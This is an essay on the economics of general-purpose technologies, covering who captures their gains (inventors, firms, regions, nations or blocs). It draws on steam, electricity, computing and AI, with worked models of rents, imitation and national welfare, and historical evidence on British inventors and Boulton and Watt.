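# Who captures the gains from a general-purpose technology: inventors, firms, regions, nations or blocs

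## What counts as a gain, and who can capture it

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those industries. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and computing. Economies took decades to reorganise around each of them, and during these transitions first Britain and later the United States rose in the world economy, but no inventor or firm came to dominate it. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and the patent expired in 1800. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) that steam had its largest effect on British productivity only in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, which began some thirty years after Watt's death.

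The same question now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). The possible winners include the companies that develop it, their suppliers and customers, and particular nations or blocs (groups of countries that share trade, technology or controls on access to them). The answer depends on what counts as a gain and on how one compares a company with a country.

### Steam, electricity and computing

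The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Such a technology spreads to most sectors (pervasiveness), gets better over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs (improvement), and makes new products and processes easier to invent and produce (innovation spawning). Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have each property to some degree, so there is no sharp line between general-purpose technologies and others. In their two cases, electricity spread more evenly through American industry than computing had by the early 2000s, but the price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster than the price of electricity had.

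Steam power spread slowly in Britain. In 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, it had only just caught up with water power, and in 1870 mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of the country's steam power. Crafts attributes much of the delay to how much coal the early engines burned. The coal needed for a given amount of power fell about fifteenfold between the engines that preceded Watt's and the high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century.

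Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and a large power station opened in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electrical era later, in 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, and end it around 1929, when adoption levelled off. They use the same one-percent threshold to start the computing era in 1971, the year of Intel's first microprocessor. Computer adoption was still rising when they wrote.

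To explain why this took so long, Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, stress the other investments that each technology required. Many textile mills, for instance, first used an electric motor only to turn the shafts that a steam engine had turned, and the larger benefits came when owners rearranged the whole factory floor. They date the three transitions to 1770–1830, 1860–1930 and 1970–2000. The first period ends just as steam was catching up with water power, so a count of who had gained from steam by 1830 would miss most of the gains.

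The steam transition overlaps with the Great Divergence, the opening of a wide gap in income per head between north-western Europe and Asia. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in 2000 that the Yangzi Delta, China's richest region, was as developed as Britain and the Netherlands as late as 1800. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, reconstruct income per head from archival records and find that the Delta kept pace only until about 1700. On these figures, steam may have widened the gap but cannot have opened it, because the Delta fell behind well over a century before steam mattered much to British growth.

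Policy writers now often ask whether AI will split the world as the Industrial Revolution did. Two examples from 2026 are *The Next Great Divergence*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), and *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, from the US Council of Economic Advisers. UNDP describes "almost no income gap" between regions in 1800 and a vast one by 1900, with the steam engine among the causes. But Broadberry and Zhai cite an estimate that income per head in the Yangzi Delta was only about half the Dutch level in the 1820s. If the leading regions were already pulling ahead before the technology arrived, the Industrial Revolution is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks.

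### Rents, real income and relative gain

People who disagree about who won a transition are often measuring different things. The narrowest measure is rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a firm, worker or asset in its present use. If a patent holder would stay in business for 10 a year but earns 15, the rent is 5. Investors look for rents, which can be a small part of the total gain. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the postwar period kept about 2.2 percent of the surplus from their innovations.

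Most of the rest shows up, if anywhere, in real income, which here includes consumer surplus, the difference between what users would have paid for something and what they did pay. Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out consumer surplus because it values goods at the prices people pay. Economic historians estimate part of it from cost savings. Crafts, for example, finds that the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in Britain fell from £7.9 in 1870 to £4.0 in 1910, at 1900 prices. He multiplies the £3.9 saved by the 9.659 million horsepower in use and gets about £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. This was a real gain, but the calculation doesn't show whether it went to mill owners, their workers or the buyers of cloth.

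The gains can be divided very unevenly for a long time. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) recounts the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution while real wages stagnated, and that wages began to follow productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Even a rise in wages can overstate the gain. Vickers and Ziebarth note that the wage increases that did occur came with longer hours, often in appalling conditions, and with higher death rates in cities.

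The third measure is relative gain, a rise in one actor's share of output or power. Shares add up to 100 percent, so a relative gain for one country is always a relative loss for others, which is not true of rents or real income. The European Union's share of world GDP fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, according to a Council of Economic Advisers paper that also argues for the Trump administration's AI policy. Europe's economies grew over those years and Europeans did not become poorer, but other economies grew faster. That counts as a gain if the measure is living standards, and as a loss if it is military or diplomatic weight.

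### Adding up a nation's gain

For a nation, the first two measures fit into one sum:

$$G = F + L + T - P$$

G is the nation's yearly gain from a technology. F is the rents of the firms located there, L is what its workers and users gain, T is the tax it collects from foreigners, and P is what it pays abroad, such as licence fees or dividends to foreign shareholders (unless F already excludes these). Taxes on the nation's own residents drop out because they only move income within the country.

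Trade economists use a shorter version of the same sum. Colacicco (2023) lists consumer surplus, producer surplus and trade-policy revenue as the standard components of welfare in models of a single market. These models usually hold wages fixed, but a general-purpose technology changes wages across the economy, so L must include workers.

All four terms are changes relative to a world without the technology, and nobody observes that world. Crafts says his method measures steam's contribution after the fact. It does not show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because that depends on what people would have invested in instead.

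The term P can be very large, because a country can host a great deal of production whose proceeds belong to people elsewhere. OECD's *Gross national income* defines gross national income as GDP plus net receipts from abroad of pay, property income (which includes dividends and some retained profits) and certain taxes. In most countries the two figures are close. In Ireland, where many multinationals book their profits, GDP in 2025 was €602 billion and gross national income was €430 billion, according to the Central Statistics Office (CSO) in _GNI* and De-Globalised Results_. The CSO also publishes a modified figure, €334 billion or 55 percent of GDP, which excludes the income of companies that have merely moved their headquarters to Ireland, as well as depreciation on intellectual property and leased aircraft.

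T is more limited than it may appear, because a tax on foreigners raises the national gain only if the foreigners end up bearing part of it. Brander and Spencer (1983), in *Trade Warfare*, work out when that happens for a country that imports a good and makes none of it. With X for the quantity imported, u(X) for its value to users, p for the price and t for the tariff per unit, the country's gain is

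$$G(t) = u(X) - pX + tX$$

which is consumer surplus plus tariff revenue. Take an invented case that fits their model. A foreign monopolist makes the good for 10 a unit, and at a price of p the country's users buy 22 − p units. Without a tariff the monopolist charges 16 and sells 6 units. Users get a surplus of 18 and the monopolist a profit of 36. Now the country imposes a tariff of 4. The monopolist raises the price only to 18, absorbing half the tariff, and sells 4 units. Consumer surplus falls to 8, but the tariff brings in 16, so the country's gain rises from 18 to 24. The monopolist's profit drops from 36 to 16.

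The country gains 6 and the foreign monopolist loses 20, so the tariff reduces the total by 14. The country gains only because the monopolist was earning a rent. If many foreign firms compete and can supply any amount at the same cost, the price rises by the full tariff and the best tariff is zero. Brander and Spencer find that for some shapes of demand, the importing country does best by subsidising the monopolist's sales.

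Now consider Home, an imaginary country with 1 million people in a world of 10 million. An inventor there produces something worth $100 million a year to the world. The inventor keeps $5 million, and other Home firms that manufacture the invention or build it into their products earn rents of $10 million. Home's workers and users gain $30 million through better pay and cheaper goods, and foreign users gain the remaining $55 million. Home's sum is 15 + 30 + 0 − 0, or $45 million. If foreign shareholders own part of the Home firms and draw $6 million in dividends, the sum falls to $39 million. If Home also collects $4 million in export duties that foreign buyers bear, it rises to $43 million.

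The first version of the split, with no dividends or duties, already produces three different winners. Home's other firms collect the most rent, twice as much as the inventor. Foreign users have the largest gain in real income. Home gains relative to the rest of the world because its income grows faster.

### Comparing firms, nations and blocs

In this example, the nation's gain of 45 includes the inventor's 5, so the figures don't show that the nation did better than the inventor. Comparing a nation's gains with those of its own firms counts the firms' money on both sides.

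Their interests do conflict, in ways that depend on who pays. Suppose the inventor raises its price and takes another $3 million. If the money comes from Home's users, Home's total stays at $45 million, or falls a little if some of them stop buying. If it comes from foreign users, Home's total rises to $48 million, and Home's government has a reason to help the inventor. Brander and Spencer describe how governments then encourage their own exporters to form cartels while taxing other countries' exports, which leaves the countries collectively worse off than if they had all held back. If the inventor's shareholders all live abroad, a price rise paid by Home's users is entirely a loss to Home.

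Comparing total gains without adjusting for population is a different mistake. In the example, foreigners receive more than Home does, 55 against 45, but there are nine times as many of them, so they receive less per person.

| | Home | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per year | $45 million | $55 million |
| Population | 1 million | 9 million |
| Gain per head | $45 | about $6 |
| Income before the invention | $1,000 million | $9,000 million |
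| Gain as a share of that income | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Share of world income, before and after | 10.0%, then 10.3% | 90.0%, then 89.7% |

Larger units capture more because they contain more people, and the world as a whole always captures all 100. If Home forms a bloc with a neighbour whose users receive 20 of the foreigners' 55, the bloc's gain is 65, but nobody in it is better off than before. A comparison between units therefore needs gains per head, or gains relative to what each unit had to begin with. By the second measure, the inventor does far better than Home, despite being a tiny part of the world economy. If its income was $1 million a year before the invention, it is now six times as large, while Home's gain is 4.5 percent.

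Even figures per head can mislead, because a large country's average combines its rich regions with its poor ones. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, the Great Divergence therefore cannot be dated by comparing the whole of China with Europe's most developed small nations. Broadberry and Zhai face the same problem when comparing Japan with China. In 1600 Japan had 17 million people and China 160 million. Japan overtook China as a whole in income per head during the eighteenth century, but it overtook the Yangzi Delta, which had around 20 million people, only after the Meiji restoration of 1868.

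## Theory: why gains leave the innovator and where they settle

In the imaginary country Home, the inventor kept only $5 million of the $100 million its invention was worth each year. According to economists, an innovator's share tends to be small because rivals copy the innovation, owners of scarce assets take part of the gains, and users build on the innovation in ways the innovator can't charge for. Copying mostly helps users, wherever they live, while the gains from scarce assets go to their owners. Nations matter in the theory because skilled workers, suppliers and institutions move less easily than ideas.

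### How quickly imitation erodes the innovator's share

Suppose an innovation creates the same value, V, every year for ever. The innovator keeps a fraction a of it at first. Imitation then wears that fraction down at a yearly rate λ, so after t years the innovator keeps only $a e^{-\lambda t}$. With a discount rate of r, the whole gain has a present value of V/r, and the innovator's part of it is

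$$\int_0^\infty aV e^{-\lambda t}e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{aV}{r+\lambda}$$

Dividing this by V/r gives the innovator's share of the total value:

$$s = \frac{a\,r}{r+\lambda}$$

Suppose an innovator starts with half the value and the discount rate is 10 percent. If erosion runs at 20 percent a year, the innovator's income halves about every three and a half years, and its share of the total is about 17 percent. If erosion runs at 200 percent a year, the income halves every four months and the share is about 2 percent. (The rate can exceed 100 percent because it applies continuously to whatever is left.) Nordhaus's estimate of 2.2 percent would fit the second case, but it would equally fit an innovator that starts with 6.6 percent of the value and loses it at 20 percent a year.

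The constant yearly gain and smooth exponential erosion are both simplifications. This table shows the share that goes to an innovator who starts with half the value, first under the assumptions above and then with one assumption changed at a time.

| | Erosion of 20% a year | Erosion of 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant gain, 10% discount rate | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| Gain grows by 5% a year | 10.0% | 1.2% |
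| Discount rate of 3% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| Innovator never loses the last 5% of the value | 20.0% | 7.1% |

The gains from a general-purpose technology keep rising for decades, as steam's did, so much of the value arrives after imitators have caught up, which reduces the inventor's share of the total. A lower discount rate also reduces that share because it gives more weight to the later years. An investor who discounts at 10 percent and a historian who adds up a century of national income can therefore disagree about how much the same inventor kept.

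The innovator's share can also erode all at once. With a constant gain and a 10 percent discount rate, a patent that gave perfect protection for 20 years and then lapsed would leave the same innovator with 43 percent. Few patents protect that well. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, David Teece observes that rivals can invent around many patents at modest cost, and that patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical inventions much better than production processes.

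The last row of the table shows that when erosion is fast, a small share of value permanently protected from rivals is worth more than everything else the innovator earns.

The formula doesn't show who receives what the innovator loses. If many imitators compete, prices fall and the gain goes to users at home and abroad. If only a few firms can imitate, they keep much of the gain as rent.

### Who owns the scarce asset

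Teece argues that some firms can't profit from an innovation because know-how earns nothing by itself. A firm has to combine it with complementary assets such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Winter, in *The Logic of Appropriability*, traces the theory from Joseph Schumpeter through Kenneth Arrow to Teece, and attributes the fame of Teece's article to how much it changed readers' basic view of the subject.

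The argument works as a decision tree:

1. Can rivals copy the innovation easily? If a patent or a secret stops them, the innovator can license it, or take its time to build whatever else it needs. Owners of petrochemical processes are often in this position, because each licensed plant depends on a catalyst that the licensee can't work out how to make.
2. If copying is easy, has the market settled on a dominant design? Until it has, the innovator should avoid committing itself to one version. De Havilland's Comet flew passengers several years before Boeing's 707 did, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had sunk too much into it to switch to the design that won.
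3. Once there is a dominant design, who controls the assets that production and sales require? If these are generic, like most of the equipment for making running shoes, the innovator can hire them. If they are specialised, the innovator should acquire them before its imitators do. If it can't, the owner of the assets or a better-placed imitator will probably take most of the profit.

Teece thinks established firms could take all the gains from an innovation in the rare case where it is easy to copy and they have a complete monopoly over the specialised assets needed to bring it to market.

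His main example is the CT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British company EMI, developed it, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. Rivals could take the machine apart and copy its essential features. Hospitals needed far more training, support and servicing for the scanner than for ordinary equipment, and EMI was slow to realise this. General Electric and Technicare already had experience selling medical equipment and a reputation for good service. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric then quickly overtook. Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979, and that year the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries. General Electric later bought what was left of the scanner business.

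The case illustrates the theory better than it tests it, because EMI's troubles had other possible causes. In 1977 the US government began requiring hospitals to get official approval before buying expensive equipment, which shrank the market just as EMI's competitors were arriving. *Three theses on AI value capture*, a 2026 essay by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, argues that EMI had to be rescued because it spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead. That spending could have ruined EMI even if its servicing had been excellent.

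Teece applies the same reasoning to nations. The American company RCA was the main developer of colour television, but neither RCA nor its American licensees could manufacture sets competitively, so American manufacturers missed most of the profit. He warned that the United States could not, in the long run, design products and leave the manufacturing to countries such as Japan, Korea and Taiwan. His warning has proved only partly right. Nvidia designs the chips on which most AI runs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo both collect rents. Firms can capture the gains from either design or manufacturing when few others can do the same work.

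General-purpose technologies make it harder for the innovator to capture the gains. *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, including Teece, 2021) extends the framework to technologies with uses in many industries. The innovator would need complementary assets in each industry, patent claims that cover uses nobody has thought of yet, and the means to watch for infringement in markets it doesn't know. The paper's example is Echelon, a Silicon Valley company that launched a networking standard for automated equipment of all kinds in 1990. Tens of millions of devices came to use the standard, but Echelon sold for only $45 million in 2018.

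Gambardella and colleagues conclude that innovators probably capture an even smaller share of the gains from general-purpose technologies than from narrow ones, though a smaller share of a much larger total can still be a lot of money. Among 7,290 inventions in a survey of European patents, stronger legal protection was associated with more licensing and less in-house use when the technology was narrow, but had no clear association with either when it was broad. These data show how firms commercialised their inventions but not how much they earned from them, so they are only limited evidence about the innovator's share.

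Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2024) made an early attempt to apply the scheme to generative AI in *Old Moats for New Models*. They found that patents gave weak protection. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in 2017. They thought companies could protect themselves better by keeping their models' trained parameters and training data secret, but did not expect secrecy to keep rivals out for long. When the parameters of Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, others built on them at once. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the new language models from startups and academic groups were derived from Llama.

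They expected complementary assets to provide more durable protection, and listed six of them:

- computing power for training
- the infrastructure for serving models to users
- safety procedures
- benchmarks
- training data that isn't public
- the feedback that users generate

Azoulay and colleagues expected a few large firms to control most of these assets, while newcomers would build applications on those firms' models. Some of the assets are scarcer than others. Computing power is scarce (Meta's planned purchase of 350,000 Nvidia chips would have cost about $10 billion at retail prices), whereas a published benchmark is available to everyone. They also described two ways their forecast could fail. A large company might give its models away for strategic reasons, or the decisive asset might be one that nobody had yet identified, in which case new companies could prevail.

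Later figures support them more on revenue than on use. Mozilla, which supports open models, reports that they now do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4 percent of the money, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Revenue understates the value of open models because part of what their makers fail to earn stays with the users, as one would expect when imitation is easy.

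### What users invent

Imitators offer something close to the original innovation. Users of a general-purpose technology also invent new things with it, and in the long run these inventions may be worth more than the technology itself. For example, factory owners rearranged their floors around electric motors, which supplied less than 5 percent of the horsepower in American manufacturing around 1900 and more than 80 percent by 1930.

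*General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) models one maker of a technology and the many industries that use it. The maker chooses the technology's quality and price, and each industry decides how much to spend on its own innovations. The crucial assumption is that the two sides' innovations reinforce each other, so that a better motor makes redesigning a factory more worthwhile, and a redesigned factory makes improving the motor more worthwhile.

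This creates an externality between the maker and its users, meaning each side's decisions affect the other in ways the price doesn't fully reflect. Suppose a better motor alone saves a mill 10, a new factory layout alone saves 10, and the two together save 100. The motor adds 90 if the mill has the new layout, and the layout adds 90 if the mill has the better motor. Paying both sides for everything they add would take 180, but there is only 100 to share. If they split it evenly, each gets 50, so a mill that has to spend 60 on the new layout won't adopt it. If the better motor costs its maker 20 to develop, the two sides give up a combined net gain of 20.

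No price for the technology gives both its maker and its users enough reason to innovate. If the maker sells at cost, users have every reason to innovate, but the maker earns nothing from improving its product. If the maker could charge each user everything the technology is worth to them, users would gain nothing from innovating. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg find that at prices in between, both sides innovate less than would be best for them jointly.

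Users of the technology also create an externality for one another. When banks buy more computers, chip makers have more reason to improve their chips, and car makers benefit from the better chips. Neither banks nor car makers consider such benefits to other industries when they decide how much to buy, and each industry would like the others to pay for the improvements.

A few very large buyers can get around this. In the 1950s and 1960s the US Defense Department was willing to pay a great deal for electronic components far more advanced than anyone could then make, and it shared the risk by guaranteeing purchases. The Bell telephone system and IBM also helped bring about fundamental advances. All later users of microelectronics benefited, including foreign ones.

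Contracts between the maker and particular users would help too, but they are hard to enforce, and industries outside the contract benefit without paying. A contract also cannot cover a use that nobody has thought of. As Bresnahan and Trajtenberg remark, few people would once have thought of carburetion, the mixing of fuel and air in a car engine, as a form of computing. A chip maker could not have charged car companies for that use in advance. If it had charged everyone a high price instead, fewer people would have experimented with its chips.

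The model is strictly about why there is too little innovation, not about why innovators get a small share of the gains. A monopolist in it could still become very rich. The prediction that users get most of the gain depends on the maker being unable to charge a different price for each use.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect the same of AI. They argue that better models are rarely what an organisation needs most, and that the gains will go to those who manage to redesign their work around the models. As a precedent, they cite the American programme to digitise hospital records, which began in 2009 and cost $27 billion. More than a decade later, physicians were spending about half their day on the records and about a quarter with patients.

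This is good evidence that adoption is difficult, but difficulty alone doesn't produce a rent. A hospital that reorganises well keeps the extra profit only until other hospitals do the same. Competition then passes the benefit on to patients and whoever pays their bills. So users gain if we count patients and payers among them, but a firm that adopts the technology may have only a temporary advantage.

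### Why escaped gains stay near their source

In the theory so far, the gains could go to users and rivals anywhere in the world. Yet many of the gains stay local. The usual explanation goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall, who described in 1890 how firms in the same trade benefit from being near one another.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but haven't written down. Teece notes that it is hard to pass on without demonstrating it, and this is easiest among people who work together or change jobs within the same town. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of recombinant DNA, the technique behind much of modern biotechnology. Its scientific basis was openly available, but for years it spread only as fast as the pioneers could train new researchers in something like an apprenticeship. Azoulay and colleagues see a similar craft in training AI models,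 where experienced engineers develop an intuition for choices that textbooks seldom cover.

Skilled workers also gain from being in a place with many employers. They can specialise without depending on one firm, and firms that come there can hire them quickly. Likewise, a supplier that makes only one unusual part needs several customers to cover its fixed costs, so it sets up near them, which then attracts more customers. Because each arrival makes the place more attractive to others, the place where an industry happened to begin can keep its advantage for a long time.

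The erosion formula can also compare a firm with its region. Suppose that local rivals copy an innovation at 200 percent a year but the know-how leaks out of the region at only 5 percent a year. If the innovator and the region as a whole both start with half of the value, the innovator ends up with about 2 percent of the total and the region with 33 percent, nearly all of which goes to others in the region.

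This calculation overstates the region's gains if its firms compete hard and sell mostly to outsiders. Local producers may then know more than anybody else and still pass most of the value on to distant customers through low prices. The region mainly keeps higher wages for skilled workers and higher rents for landowners. The know-how may also spread. In 2022 Meta released a large language model along with its engineers' logbooks, which recorded many of the craft-like steps in training the model.

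### Institutions as assets that a state can supply

Some complementary assets can't belong to any one firm. A company that pays to train engineers may lose them to its competitors, so it trains too few. Nor can it provide the courts that enforce its patents and contracts. A technical standard has little use until other firms adopt it, and a new company can't create the banks and investors that would finance its factories. A state can supply or support all of these, and they serve every firm within its borders. Jeffrey Ding's theory of national advantage, which stresses the schools and professions that spread technical skills, belongs to this line of thought.

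The theory predicts that a nation gains from a technology when its institutions suit the use of that technology, wherever it was invented. Teece makes a similar point when he suggests that the capacity to innovate may be the last advantage a declining economy loses. Such a country still makes discoveries, but the factories and skills that turn them into income are elsewhere.

Institutions can also hold a country back. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg hypothesized that institutions change more slowly than leading technologies, so an economy that has arranged its schools, standards and laws around one general-purpose technology may be stuck with the wrong ones when the next arrives. They proposed this as a subject for historical research and did not test it.

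A state can withhold complementary assets as well as supply them. If a government closes its market to a foreign innovator's exports and investment, the innovator may have to license its technology to local firms, and on worse terms if the government makes those firms negotiate as one. Teece argues that a country whose only special asset is its own customers can redirect only the profit on sales to them, but that if it is also the cheapest place in the world to make the product, it can claim part of the profit on worldwide sales.

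### When a firm keeps the gains

A firm can still keep a large share of the gains if it has a lasting secret, a product that people can't easily leave, a lead that grows with use, or control of something everybody else needs.

Teece contrasts the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, a lasting secret, with the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, which is almost impossible to protect.

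A firm may not need a secret if its product has network effects, meaning it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Azoulay and colleagues point out that rivals understood the technology behind Google's, Meta's and Amazon's platforms well enough but still could not win over those companies' customers. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that AI labs have this protection. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a company that has built its software on one AI model can switch to another by changing a setting.

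Learning from use helped Google beat Microsoft in search. More searches led to better results, which attracted more searches. In the formula, λ falls towards zero, or even below it. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that this may not carry over to AI, because the most useful data sit on customers' own servers, usually under contracts that forbid the labs to train on them, and because the frontier labs' advantage in scale over their open-weight rivals is much smaller than Google's was over Microsoft. They accept that coding may be an exception and treat AI that improves itself as the extreme case.

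Control of a bottleneck is the most secure position because it does not depend on staying ahead of imitators. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think that TSMC, Nvidia and the makers of memory chips hold this position in AI today. AI chips used 9 percent of the output of one of TSMC's advanced production lines in 2025, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis projected 60 percent for 2026. The owner of a bottleneck may still charge less than it could. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, Nvidia and TSMC ration their products at prices well below what buyers would pay because they want the market to grow. The production chain also runs through the United States, Taiwan, Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, so a bloc may be able to control a bottleneck that no member could control alone.

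Other economists think the AI labs are better protected than this. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, find economies of scale and scope that could tip the market towards a few companies. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, goes further, treating concentration as a lasting result of the way AI develops, since progress comes from ever larger investments in computing and each round builds on the previous one. But an industry can have few firms and low profits at the same time, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. If three or four labs offer similar models, they may compete away most of the gain. Keeping up with rivals is also expensive. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that frontier training costs have multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. The number of labs is therefore weak evidence of who captures the gains, and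 profits over several years would be better evidence. Across the wider economy, the OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) finds that generative AI seems to create opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have stronger capabilities.

The rents that AI labs do keep are a cost to the countries that import AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model such a country. Local firms adopt AI to cut costs, some workers lose their jobs and move to lower-paid work, and the fees the firms pay go abroad. A foreign monopolist can charge for access, for use, or for both, so a government that caps one fee leads it to raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton find that the country gains broadly only if competition or regulation puts pressure on both fees and the displaced workers find productive work. Otherwise the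 country can end up poorer than it was without AI, even though its firms produce more cheaply.

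## What inventors, firms and workers earned

Theory explains why innovators tend to keep little of the value they create, but measuring their share requires wills, account books, wage series and records of company profits. These sources show that many inventors of the Industrial Revolution died rich even though most of the gain went to other people. Computing is harder to judge because a few of its firms have earned very large profits for decades.

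### Inventors in the Industrial Revolution

Most of the cotton industry's famous inventors earned little from patents. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, ruined himself in lawsuits against people who used it without paying. Samuel Crompton never patented his spinning mule. Parliament gave him £5,000 in 1812, and he lost it in a failed business. Richard Arkwright, whose water frame moved spinning into factories, was worth about £500,000 when he died in 1792. But he made most of that after other manufacturers had stopped honouring his patents.

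The economic historian Gregory Clark (2002), in *Modern Interpretations of the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that Britain rewarded innovators any better than earlier societies had. Patent owners won only 7 of the 18 infringement cases from 1750 to 1799 whose verdicts are known. Winning could also take years. John Heathcoat, who patented a lace-making machine in 1808, had to drop a case in 1813 because a copyist had left a line out of the patent. By the time he won in 1816, 156 people were reportedly making or using his machines without a licence. He then licensed 700 machines for £10,000 a year, a very large income, but many unlicensed machines kept running and pushed down the price of lace.

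Secrecy sometimes worked better. Henry Bessemer found a way to make gilt powder, used for decoration, at about 5 percent of the German cost. To keep the method secret, he ordered the parts of his machines from several firms and assembled them with his two brothers-in-law behind a double set of doors. He made huge profits for years.

If innovative cotton firms could have kept their improvements to themselves, they should have earned unusually high profits. Clark cites the accounts of Samuel Greg and partners, who spun cotton by machine and made 11.7 percent a year between 1796 and 1819, when a safe investment paid about 5 percent. Richard Hornby and partners made almost the same, 11.4 percent, in handloom weaving, which no new machine had yet transformed. William Grey and partners made less than 2 percent. Three firms are a tiny sample, but they were among the more successful, so the average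 firm probably did worse.

The largest British fortunes are consistent with this. Of the 379 men who died between 1860 and 1879 and left at least £500,000, only 17 were textile magnates, although textiles made up about 11 percent of national output. Inherited land accounted for 256 of these fortunes.

Famous inventors and very rich men are unusual, so studying them reveals little about the typical inventor. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, assembled a broader sample of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830. Most were engineers, mechanics and craftsmen who improved and installed other people's inventions and made smaller ones of their own. Forty percent of the sample never took out a patent. Meisenzahl and Mokyr think the average return on a patent may even have been negative, given fees and lawsuits, and that people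 kept applying partly because a few conspicuous successes made patents look more profitable than they were. Among those whose livelihood is known, 64 percent worked for themselves throughout their careers. Many of them relied on being first or on a reputation for good work.

Bottomley (2019), in *The returns to invention during the British industrial revolution*, looked up what people on this list were worth when they died, and found that they were far richer than other men. To check whether they had simply come from rich families, he also traced the brothers of 143 of them. His counts give these percentages:

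| Estate at death | Adult men, 1858 | 422 inventors | 143 inventors with a traced brother | Their 253 brothers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000, or no will | 94.4% | 38.6% | 25.2% | 58.9% |
| £1,000 to £10,000 | 4.6% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| £10,000 to £50,000 | 0.8% | 22.5% | 30.8% | 9.5% |
| £50,000 or more | 0.2% | 14.2% | 19.6% | 4.3% |

The inventors' brothers were much better off than ordinary men, so family background explains a good part of the inventors' wealth, but not all of it. Half of the inventors with a traced brother left at least £10,000, compared with 14 percent of the brothers.

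Bottomley's data show that successful invention paid, not that invention paid in general, as he concludes. Meisenzahl and Mokyr took the inventors' names from biographical dictionaries and industry histories, which mostly record people who succeeded, so someone who spent everything on a machine that never worked is probably missing from the list. Comparing inventors with their brothers doesn't solve this problem. Only the inventors were selected for success, so they could be richer than their brothers even if invention lost money on average.

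Clark and Bottomley disagree less than it seems, because an inventor can be rich compared with his neighbours and still keep very little of the value he created. By the 1860s, a century of improvements in textile production was adding roughly £169 million a year to British incomes. A hundred fortunes the size of Arkwright's would have totalled less than a third of one year's gain. This comparison somewhat understates how much Arkwright kept of the value he created, since much of the gain came from other people's work. *After the great inventions* (2021) finds that cotton spinning gained more from later, smaller improvements than from the original switch to machines. The later improvements made the machines larger and faster and reduced the number of workers they needed.

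### What Boulton and Watt charged for steam

James Watt and the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton came closer than the cotton inventors to charging for a technology according to its value. In 1775 Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800, and the two men became partners for those 25 years. At first they made only a few important parts, such as valves. Customers paid to have the engines built, often by local engineers, and then paid the partners a yearly fee. According to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine* (Pole, 1844), the fee was one-third of the value of the fuel that Watt's improvements saved. For example, if an engine saved a mine 196 tons of coal a year at £1 a ton, the mine owed the partners about £65 and kept the other £131 or so of the saving.

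Cornwall's copper mines were ideal customers. They were deep and wet, and their coal came by sea from Swansea, so they had a lot to gain from burning less of it. O'Sullivan (2021) notes in *Power & Profit* that Cornwall provided most of the partnership's profits in its early decades.

Factories paid much less than mines. In 1782 Watt calculated that he could charge no more than £20 a year for an engine to drive one mill, which he thought would hardly be worth the trouble. Boulton and Watt therefore earned most of their money from pumping water out of mines. Many of steam's later gains came from factories, railways and ships, often after the patent had expired.

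Even in Cornwall the fee was hard to defend. According to Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, the mines' investors threatened to switch to a rival engine made by the Hornblower family, but held back because the Hornblowers couldn't yet get one to work satisfactorily. O'Sullivan finds that Boulton and Watt had substantially overestimated how much their engines would save the mines and had ignored the problem of selling the extra copper. In 1785 Boulton helped found a cartel to hold up the price of copper, but it failed.

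The money also came slowly. Boulton had already put much of his two wives' fortune into his other business, which made buttons and other small metal goods. The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour* says his bank pressed him to repay large loans just when the engine business needed new ones.

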